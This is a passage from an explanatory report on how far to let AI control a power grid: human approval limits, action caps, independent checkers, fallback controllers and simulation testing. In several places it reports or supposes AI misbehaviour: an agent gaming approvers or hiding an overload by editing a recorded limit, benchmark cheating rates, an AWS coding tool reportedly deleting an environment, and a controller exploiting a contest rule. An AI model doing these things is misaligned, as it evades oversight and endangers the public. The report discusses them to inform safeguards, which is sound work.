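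The number of decisions also limits how much people can check. Reviewing all 288 of the AI's daily decisions at three minutes each would take 14.4 hours, so dispatchers would probably check only the orders it proposes. With perhaps 20 of those a day, this would take an hour, but dispatchers would miss the cases where the AI should have proposed an order and didn't.

### Attention and skill

A person who has enough time to check an order may still not check it properly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simple simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, people using it missed the problem more often than people working without an aid. Some also followed the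 aid's wrong advice when the instruments plainly contradicted it. The participants were students, and trained dispatchers may do better, but they have little reason to stay suspicious of an AI that is nearly always right.

The most extensive recent figures come from programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude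 Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. Dispatchers are responsible for a real grid and would see perhaps 20 orders a day, rather than 50 in a sitting. Willison, a programmer who comments on AI, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

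People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, since a programmer may dislike a safe plan. Even so, the contrast with smaller decisions favours having dispatchers review the next day's switching plan over having them click through each order as it arrives.

People may approve an agent's actions in advance less often as they gain experience with it. The Decoder reports another Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something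 goes wrong. That can be sensible in programming, where people can often undo a mistake, but on a grid the interruption would usually come too late.

At 20 proposals a day, the regional grid's AI would make 7,300 a year. If one in a thousand is dangerous, dispatchers would see about seven dangerous proposals a year. If they catch 90% of these, fewer than one a year would get through, but if they catch 13.6%, as the testers did, about six would. Assessors should not assume the 90% rate without first planting dangerous proposals in a simulator and counting how many the dispatchers stop. Dispatchers also need a source of information that the AI lacks, because if both rely on the same faulty sensor, the dispatchers will approve the AI's wrong order.

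Feng and colleagues also worry, more speculatively, that an agent whose aims differ from its user's might learn to exploit an inattentive approver and gradually get riskier actions approved. EASA (2026) says more generally that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

Supervising an automated system also erodes the skills needed to supervise it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. People then spend most of their time watching a system that rarely fails, which they do badly, and lose practice in the work they must take over when it does fail. The first generation of supervisors manages because they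 once did the job by hand. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer installed because it decides better or faster than people do.

On this argument, a more reliable AI needs more spending on training its supervisors, because they get less practice from real failures. The regional grid could have dispatchers choose the switching orders themselves one day a week and see the AI's proposals only afterwards. This would keep them in practice and let the grid compare their choices with the AI's. But one quiet day a week would not prepare them for an ice storm, so they would also need regular simulator sessions.

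### Choose a level for each function and situation

The assessor can set the AI's authority in five steps.

1. List the situations the grid can be in. For each one, consider reading, analysis, choice and action separately.
2. For each situation, write down how long the grid has before harm becomes irreversible, first if nobody acts and then if the AI sends a wrong order. Use the short end of each range.
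3. Measure how long dispatchers take, on a busy night shift, to check a proposal and to reverse a bad order. Count approval as a safeguard only if checking fits within the time available and dispatchers catch planted errors. Count supervision only if reversal fits.
4. Where people are too slow, look first for something simpler, such as more spare capacity, protective equipment or an order approved in advance. Let the AI act alone only if it is fast enough to help, a wrong order could do only limited damage, and the evidence covers that authority in that situation.
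5. Name the person who may change the level. If it is unclear which situation applies, use the stricter level. The AI must not be able to raise its own.

For the regional grid, with an AI that has not yet left the simulator, the result might look like this:

| Situation | Reading and analysis | Choosing the order | Moving the breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 rule met | AI | Dispatcher; the AI may suggest | Dispatcher |
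| N-1 rule broken, nothing overloaded | AI | AI proposes, dispatcher decides | Dispatcher |
| Slight overload | AI | Dispatcher, from options reviewed in advance where possible | Dispatcher |
| Severe overload | Protective equipment | Protective equipment | Protective equipment |
| Measurements conflict | Dispatcher; the AI flags the conflict | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| Restoring power after a blackout | Dispatcher, with the AI's help | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |

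People also keep the decisions that govern all these rows. For example, letting the AI relieve an overload by leaving a hospital with a single supply line means choosing between two risks to the public. Managers and dispatchers should make that choice beforehand and write it into the AI's limits, which is the role Sharma and Pursiainen intend for a human in command.

If later evidence justifies letting the AI move breakers alone, it should start in the first row, on lightly loaded lines where even a wrong order would keep every line within its limits and give dispatchers time to reverse it. The benefit there is small. Sharma and Pursiainen's case for full automation is strongest when seconds count, but nobody could correct the AI's first mistake in that time.

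## Limit the damage a wrong action can do

When people cannot correct an AI's wrong order in time, engineers have to restrict beforehand what the order can do. These restrictions form the AI's *operating envelope*, the conditions and action limits within which it may act. An AI can be ready to act inside a narrow envelope but not a wide one.

The regional grid's worst credible spread of about 75 failures was calculated for a storm, with a propagation rate (r) of 0.7, and three wrong orders before dispatchers could stop the AI. The grid operator could make the AI wait after every order until a dispatcher confirms the result, and could also suspend it in storms. Without the storm days, the grid's ten years of records contain 440 outages in 340 cascades, so r falls to 100/440, or about 0.23.

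| Envelope | Wrong orders before a person steps in | r | Average number of failures | Number exceeded about once in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, in a storm | 3 | 0.7 | 10 | 75 |
| One order at a time, in a storm | 1 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 50 |
| One order at a time, never in a storm | 1 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 6 |

The AI makes the same mistakes in all three rows. Limiting it to one order at a time cuts the average by two-thirds but the worst credible spread by only a third, because one failure in a storm can still start a large cascade. Suspending it during storms helps far more, but the grid then loses the AI's assistance when lines are most likely to fail.

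*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that engineers restrict the authority of an AI that controls machinery and is too complicated to verify fully. The AI may then act only while the conditions that make its actions safe are met.

### Knight Capital's missing limits

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The software was ordinary trading code, and the original mistake was small. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

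Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

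A technician installed the new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On August 1, orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

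Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg there as well.

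The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the program almost immediately. Knight also had no automatic cap for the whole firm and did not compare the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. That comparison would have exposed the fault, because the program was trading far more than customers had asked for.

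In an earlier, smaller incident in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Caps on actions and access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have many of the limits that Knight lacked. A firm must test an algorithm away from live trading and make sure it works in stressed markets. Before deployment, the firm must limit the algorithm's positions, the price, value and number of its orders, and the number of financial instruments it trades and venues it uses. The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits even if the algorithm has succeeded on another venue. A grid operator could likewise set cautious limits on a vendor's AI that has worked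 well for a neighbouring operator.

During trading, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or too far from a normal price. A strategy that repeats itself more than a set number of times must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This would have cancelled any of Knight's orders that were still waiting, but not its 4 million completed trades. An off-switch on a grid would do even less, because it could only prevent the next command.

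Capping single actions does not prevent harm that builds up from many acceptable ones. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check the running total of small orders against the large order they came from, so that a program cannot get stuck in a loop. This expectation appears in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding but describes the check that Knight needed.

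Caps are also weak if people can dismiss them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found that the order set off 711 alerts. Only 65 were hard blocks, and the trader overrode the rest in a pop-up window without having to read them all. No block applied to the order's total value. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, because the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day.

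Caps also block good actions. If relieving an overload takes three switching orders and the AI must wait for confirmation after each, the line may disconnect before the AI finishes. Caps are still worth having on automation meant to protect the system. After its October 2025 outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity its automatic health checks could remove at once.

Access permissions are another kind of cap, since software cannot delete what its account has no permission to delete. They are central to a dispute about Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system the previous December. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

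Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls, a user error, caused the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. The interruption affected only a tool for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

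Amazon does not appear to dispute that AI was involved, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes it as calling that involvement a "coincidence". The incident is weak evidence that AI is more dangerous than a person with the same access, because outsiders do not know how often people make such mistakes. But deciding what a tool may access is part of deciding whether it is ready to act, so blaming the permissions does not show that the decision to let the tool act was sound. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

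Limits on an AI's own access do not cover people who act on its advice. In March 2026, Amazon said one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

### A checker between the AI and the breakers

An independent checker approves each proposed action only if it stays within known physical limits. On the regional grid, the checker repeats the N-1 test for every order the AI proposes. Each order requires 401 calculations, or about six seconds at the speed the AI already requires. If an order fails the test, the checker sends it to a dispatcher and identifies the line failure that would cause an overload.

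Suppose four identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, feed a town, and the AI proposes to disconnect one to relieve an overload elsewhere. If the town draws 190 megawatts, the other three lines will carry about 63 each. If one of those then fails, the last two will carry 95 each, so the checker allows the order. If the town draws 210 megawatts, the three lines will carry 70 each, but another failure would leave the last two with 105 each. The checker holds this order, even though the disconnection alone would not overload any line.

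Now suppose the measurements are 5% too low. The town draws 210 megawatts, but the AI and the checker both receive a figure of 199.5. The checker calculates that the last two lines would carry 99.75 megawatts each and approves the order. The overload happens only when another line fails, so until then the log shows a successful check followed by a successful action.

In a *correlated failure*, the AI and its safeguard fail together because they share data. This can make a checker far less reliable than its miss rate suggests. Suppose the AI proposes seven dangerous orders a year and the checker misses one dangerous order in a hundred. If its misses were unrelated to the AI's mistakes, one dangerous order would get through about every 14 years. But if two of the seven come from faulty measurements that the checker also uses, about two will get through every year.

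If the checker adds a safety margin by treating each line's limit as 95 megawatts instead of 100, it will reject the order despite the faulty reading. But the town can then draw only 190 measured megawatts with three lines in service. If replacing the lost 10 megawatts with local power costs an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, the margin costs $300 for every hour the town needs them.

Engineers can also compare readings. The power entering a substation must nearly match the power leaving it, so one bad sensor usually stands out, but an error that lowers every reading by the same proportion does not. A second, separate set of instruments provides a better check, as long as the same faulty software does not process both sets of readings.

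Even with perfect measurements, the checker misses whatever the N-1 test misses, and it can't catch the AI's failure to propose a needed order. It should run immediately before the breaker moves so that its result doesn't go out of date, as the Enactor's did at Amazon.

Dispatchers may sometimes need to send an order that the checker has rejected. The European trading rules allow such an override for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. A grid operator could similarly require a second dispatcher to agree, which is slower than clicking through a warning but harder to do without thinking.

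### A simpler controller that takes over

A checker can block a bad order, but it cannot relieve the overload that led the AI to propose it. The *Simplex* architecture adds a controller that can relieve the overload. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

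*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unproven, and the other is slow but proven correct. A verified checker prevents the fast program from changing any items and then tests whether its list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

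In a physical system, the monitor often cannot tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is to allow a command only if the system will stay in a state that the simple controller can handle. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary software is based on the control rules of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary software can handle.

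For the town, the simple controller could be a fixed rule that raises output at a local power station when a line is overloaded. Suppose the station can add 2 megawatts a minute. If the last two lines carry 105 megawatts each, together they are 10 megawatts over their limits, and the station needs five minutes to supply that much. A slightly overloaded line takes ten minutes to disconnect, so the rule works in time. If the town drew 230 megawatts, the station would need fifteen minutes, and the lines would disconnect first.

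The backup can therefore protect the town from the order that the checker wrongly passed, but only if its monitor uses different instruments from the checker's. With the same faulty measurements, the monitor would show 99.75 megawatts on each line and never start the power station. It must also detect when the station is closed for maintenance, because the AI's envelope must then be narrower.

Engineers disagree about how thoroughly they need to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one group that wants strict verification of the backup and the monitor, so that engineers can use an advanced controller they cannot verify. Another group makes no assumptions about the backup. Its systems continually compute a safe course of action and can switch to the latest one at any time. This is more flexible, but on a grid it would depend heavily on accurate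 measurements. The paper's example of a backup is an aircraft system that uses a preset roll and pull to avoid hitting the ground. No single manoeuvre is as reliably safe on a grid, so the stricter approach suits a grid better, with a small set of backup actions that engineers can test thoroughly.

Another drawback of the traditional Simplex design is that the backup keeps control for good once it takes over, so one false alarm ends the AI's usefulness (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). *Neural Simplex Architecture* presents a version that can hand control back to the AI and retrain it while the system is running. The regional grid could hand control back with a dispatcher's approval, but retraining the AI in service would undermine the evidence for its readiness level.

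### Delays, reserves and market pauses

Delays and reserves loosen the coupling, so they can limit the damage from errors that nobody predicted. A delay gives people time to cancel an action. In logistics, a company can hold unusual orders overnight with little disruption. In the warehouse example, the AI raised the reorder point from 260 pallets to 360 after one busy week. A limit of 10% a week would have kept the new reorder point to 286 and given planners time to look into the cause. But if the higher demand was real, the limit might cause the warehouse to run out of stock.

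On the regional grid, dispatcher approval already uses nine of the ten minutes before a slightly overloaded line disconnects, so adding a two-minute delay would make the order too late. Delays are more suitable when the grid breaks the N-1 rule but no line is overloaded yet.

A reserve absorbs an error up to a certain size, often in only one direction. The warehouse's 60 spare pallets protect it if the AI orders too little, but not if it orders too much. The reserve also costs money even when nobody needs it, so an AI told to cut costs may shrink it. The limit that protects the reserve should therefore be in the checker, where the AI cannot change it.

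Exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast. A pause can interrupt a feedback loop between many firms' programs even when each program is within its own limits, as happened in the 2010 flash crash. It is less useful against one firm's mistake, such as Knight's. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks Knight traded, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half the trades. A pause triggered by a 10% move would probably have left Knight trading in most of the others. Pauses also stop people who have good reasons to trade, and some traders may rush to sell before a pause begins.

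The operator can suspend the AI even though the power grid has to keep running. On the regional grid, this could happen automatically if a line disconnects within ten minutes of one of the AI's orders, or if the checker rejects three orders in an hour. These rules would stop a run of bad orders but wouldn't prevent a single disastrous one, and some suspensions would be false alarms.

### A rehearsed fallback

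When the operator suspends the AI, simpler automation or a manual procedure takes over as a *fallback*. On the regional grid, dispatchers would go back to choosing the switching orders themselves. A fallback helps only if someone notices the problem while there is still time to act.

Switching off the AI leaves every breaker where the AI last put it, so dispatchers may take over a grid layout they have never seen. Undoing the changes all at once could cause new overloads, so each step back needs its own N-1 test. If the AI has moved twelve breakers and dispatchers need three minutes for each, returning to the normal layout takes 36 minutes. Limiting the AI to five breakers out of their normal positions at any time would cut this to 15 minutes, but the AI would then have to leave some overloads to the dispatchers.

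Knight and AWS both had to improvise during their failures. The European trading rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test their arrangements every year. AWS said it was building tests for its recovery procedure.

In a simulator drill set on a busy day, the regional grid operator should switch off the AI in the middle of a task and time how long the dispatchers take to restore the normal layout. If they need five minutes per breaker instead of three, the operator should lower the cap from five breakers to three.

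## Test in simulation, then alongside human operators

A drill like this tests the dispatchers, but the AI also needs its own tests, starting in simulation, where a mistake does no harm. Engineers usually train grid agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. As *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, this trial and error can't be done on a physical network.

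### Five tests, in order

| Test | What happens | What engineers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | The AI reads recorded data from past days | Whether it copes with real, messy measurements | What its orders would have led to |
| Simulation | The AI controls a software model of the grid | What its orders lead to, in many rare situations | Anything the model leaves out |
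| Hardware in the loop | Real control equipment runs against a simulated grid | Delays, lost messages, reactions of protective equipment | Faults in equipment that isn't on the test bench |
| Shadow mode | The AI reads live data and software records its decisions | Late or missing data, bad proposals on today's grid | How the grid responds to its orders |
| Advice | Dispatchers see its proposals and may reject them | How people use it, and what the accepted orders do | How it would perform with nobody filtering |

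Replaying records of past operations is an inexpensive way to test the AI. Engineers should train it on older years and replay newer ones, because an AI that trained on a storm has already seen how it went. But the recording doesn't change in response to the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI would have opened a breaker at 2 pm that dispatchers left closed. The recording for 2:05 still shows the breaker closed, so engineers can't learn what the AI would have done next.

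A simulator reacts to the AI by recalculating the flows after every order, but it can't test the AI on anything its designers left out. Many researchers use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), who built the *MARL2GRID-TR* tests on it, acknowledge that the simulator omits very fast changes and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment and inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid). The tests also don't enforce the N-1 rule explicitly. The Iberian blackout involved voltage swings and generators that disconnected within about 90 seconds, so an AI could pass thousands of these tests without facing anything like it.

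For the regional grid, hardware-in-the-loop testing is the test that could raise the AI's link to the breaker controls above integration level 3. Engineers might let a breaker move but block the message confirming it. The AI could then resend the order or keep calculating as if the line were still in service. Because the test runs at the speed of the real equipment, one bench can run 96 scenarios a day at 15 minutes each, far fewer than a software simulator.

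Marchesini and colleagues put shadow mode after offline simulation. One advantage over replay is that nobody can tune the AI to data that doesn't exist yet. But as in replay, the AI never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. It makes 25,920 of them in 90 days, one every five minutes, but dispatchers run the grid, so each situation it receives is the product of their decisions. Once the AI has real control and has moved five breakers, it may be working with a layout it has never encountered. Engineers can load each live situation into a simulator, carry out the AI's order there and let the AI continue for an hour, but then they are relying on the simulator again.

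Agreement with the dispatchers is a poor measure of the AI's performance in shadow mode, because several orders may relieve the same overload and dispatchers make mistakes. Suppose the AI proposes 20 orders a day, or 1,800 in 90 days, and 300 differ from what the dispatchers did. Engineers should recalculate the flows for all 1,800, because the AI and the dispatchers may have agreed after relying on the same faulty reading.

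When the AI moves on to giving advice, some of its recommendations reach the grid for the first time. Engineers can then compare the flows it predicted with the flows that followed, but only for recommendations that dispatchers accept. If dispatchers reject everything that looks odd, engineers won't learn how the grid responds to odd recommendations, which are the most likely to surprise people later.

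### The grid competitions

Most public evidence about AI that switches power lines comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE started in 2019. The first competition used a small network with 20 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

The 2020 contest was much harder and drew over 300 participants. Each agent ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*). It could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power stations. A line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the week ended early if any customers lost supply. In one track, an "opponent" program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track varied the share of renewable power.

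Agents scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs. Final scores were averages over 24 weeks. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with scores of 59.26 and 51.06.

Those averages don't show the conditions in which the agents failed. In the track with the opponent, the top agents left nine of the 24 weeks unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the other track, they left seven unfinished, all with larger shares of renewable power. Some of those weeks had 32% renewables, slightly above the 30% maximum in the training data.

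Learning also mattered less than the contest's name suggests. Every top-ten team in both tracks had its agent simulate candidate actions before choosing one. One team came second in the renewables track by searching a fixed list of 200 actions, without any reinforcement learning. Another did well on the practice weeks but lost 10 points on the hidden ones. This is a good reason for an assessor to withhold some test cases from the vendor.

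Later agents did better. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 winner survived 82% of the time, compared with 75% for a version that only adjusted power stations, and cut the cost of those adjustments by 60%. Its designers expected smaller savings on a real grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), an agent kept a small grid of 14 substations running for 98.43% of the maximum time, compared with 10.5% when no action was taken. That grid is simple enough to serve as a sandbox, and a high score there is weak evidence about a grid with 400 elements.

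### The 2026 results from AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic control, running from October 2023 to March 2027 according to AIODP, a catalogue of AI research projects. Its evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The plan also covers operators' workload and trust, according to the official progress report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

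The project's 2026 grid challenge used a network with 118 substations and 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. The controller lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable power and changes to power stations. It has no learned decision rule, and the team found no detectable benefit from adding learned components.

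The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, so it failed in about one of every eleven. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. In the team's own tests, it completed 706 of 764 weeks, compared with 152 for a baseline that took no action.

Part of this success came from a quirk in the rules. The challenge's opponent cancelled an attack on a region if any of the lines it could target there was already disconnected, so the controller kept one of those lines disconnected in each region unless the grid was too heavily loaded. In the team's own tests, the controller faced only 62 attacks. When the team stopped it from disconnecting those lines, it faced 2,378 attacks and completed 679 weeks.

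Storms don't follow such a rule, and a real grid that keeps lines disconnected has fewer paths left when something fails. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain this and warn that a smarter attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. A vendor might be less candid, or might not know what its AI had learned to exploit. The assessor should ask how the AI got its score and repeat the test with the opponent's rules changed.

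*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with doing nothing in the same 90 simulated episodes, to check whether the controller makes good situations worse. Doing nothing led to blackouts in 48 episodes. The controller prevented 37 of these and caused none in the other 42. Comparing individual episodes is more informative than measuring the average failure rate, which can fall even if the controller causes blackouts in a few episodes that would otherwise have been safe. The assessor should also count harmful actions that don't cause a blackout, such as an order that overloads a line for a few minutes.

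### Language models in grid simulators

Researchers have also begun to test language models on grid tasks. In *FLARE* (2026), five small models tried to restore power on a local network while some of the measurements were missing or wrong. An automatic guard checked each proposal with a full power-flow calculation. It rejected 15,706 proposals, 15,142 of which would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action got through. The guard kept the network safe in this experiment, though larger models may do much better.

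*RestoreBench* (2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each had to repair 46 simulated grids for which the power-flow calculation could find no solution. Some attempts failed because the model never found a repair, and others because it proposed an invalid action, ran out of time or wrote its answer in a form the software could not read. These failures need different remedies. A checker can block an invalid action, but an unreadable answer during an overload leaves dispatchers with no proposal and less time to act.

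The wording of an agent's instructions can affect its results as much as the physics of the grid. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that four agents did well overall on three planning tasks. But when they looked for the most dangerous line failures, they put cost ahead of whether the grid could operate at all, because the prompt mentioned cost first. A power engineer would have known that a possible blackout matters more than higher costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished in the fewest steps but missed a failure that left the grid with no workable solution.

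A fluent explanation can make a mistake of this kind harder to spot, so *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) scores each answer with a program that recalculates the physics and ignores the agent's explanation. The agent runs in a separate environment and can't reach the scoring program, since a written instruction not to look would not stop it. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov treated this as a sign that the task might be wrong, and in one case found a bug in the scoring program.

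### What to measure besides average success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton, gives a simple measure of consistency. Researchers run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One solves the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. A grid operator could keep the first agent away from the 20 tasks it fails, but the second might fail on any task. If a model always gives the same answer to the same readings, as the regional grid's AI does, engineers should change the readings slightly between runs. If a 1% change in one measurement leads to a completely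 different order, they need to find out why.

The Princeton group tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

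To test unfamiliar inputs, Fuxjäger and colleagues had their agent plan a day's switching from a forecast and then changed the wind. In one version, all wind farms produced 10% more than forecast, and in another, 10% less. In two others, output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the planned actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing, but a few made them far worse, with what the paper calls "potentially disastrous overflows". An assessor should look at those few actions individually. Some may depend on a forecast being almost exactly right, and the operator could remove them from the AI's list.

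An agent can estimate its overall accuracy correctly and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it assigns 90% confidence to every order and 90% are sound, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help dispatchers find the unsound 10%. The Princeton group found that recent models had become better at estimating their overall accuracy, but not consistently better at separating successes from failures.

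*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 grid competition, in which agents could warn a simulated operator that they were about to fail. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Each warning used up some of the operator's limited attention, so an agent could not warn all the time. The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 weeks and failed in the other eight. One gave a valid warning before five of its failures, and the other before four.

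The organisers also tried a simple alarm that went off when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. Paired with an agent that did nothing, it gave a useful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios. Paired with a more capable agent, it did so in only 10, partly because some warnings were wasted on problems that the agent then solved. A grid operator who upgrades the AI should therefore test its alarm again, even if the alarm itself hasn't changed.

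Current models differ widely on general tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

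An AI may break rules to reach a goal. If it is rewarded for having few overloads, it might discover that it can edit a line's recorded limit, which would remove the overload from the screen while the line kept heating up. Engineers can build a forbidden shortcut like this into the simulator and count how often the AI takes it. The security company Gray Swan measured cheating across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra had the lowest cheating rate in that test but the highest guessing rate of the models above, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

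These general results transfer only partly to a control room. They concern language models, and a trained model that picks from a fixed list of switching actions has fewer ways to cheat and no trivia to guess. Results also depend on the instructions, tools and settings around a model. Nobody knows how often the job would offer a tempting shortcut, so multiplying 0.8% by the 7,300 proposals that the regional grid's AI would make in a year does not give a valid prediction of 58 cases of cheating. Declining to answer also matters more during an overload than on a quiz, because dispatchers must then take over the problem with several minutes already gone. The general tests are more useful for choosing between language models, or for deciding which behaviour to look for in the grid operator's own simulator.

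### Several AI systems at once

An AI that passes every test on its own may still do harm when it operates alongside other AIs. Marchesini and colleagues divided simulated grids among several learning agents, each in charge of its own area. On the 14-substation grid, the best method kept power flowing for 79% of the test period, compared with 18% when the agents did nothing. On the 118-substation grid, the same method failed at switching, partly because actions that relieved lines in one agent's area often overloaded distant lines in another's.

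Suppose the regional grid and its neighbour use copies of the same AI. Each copy finds an overloaded line in its own area and picks an order that shifts 15 megawatts onto the same line between the two grids, which has room for 20 more. Each copy's checker rates the order safe because it calculates the effect as if the other grid will stay as it is. If both orders go out in the same five-minute cycle, the connecting line ends up 10 megawatts over its limit, a problem that no test with one copy would reveal.

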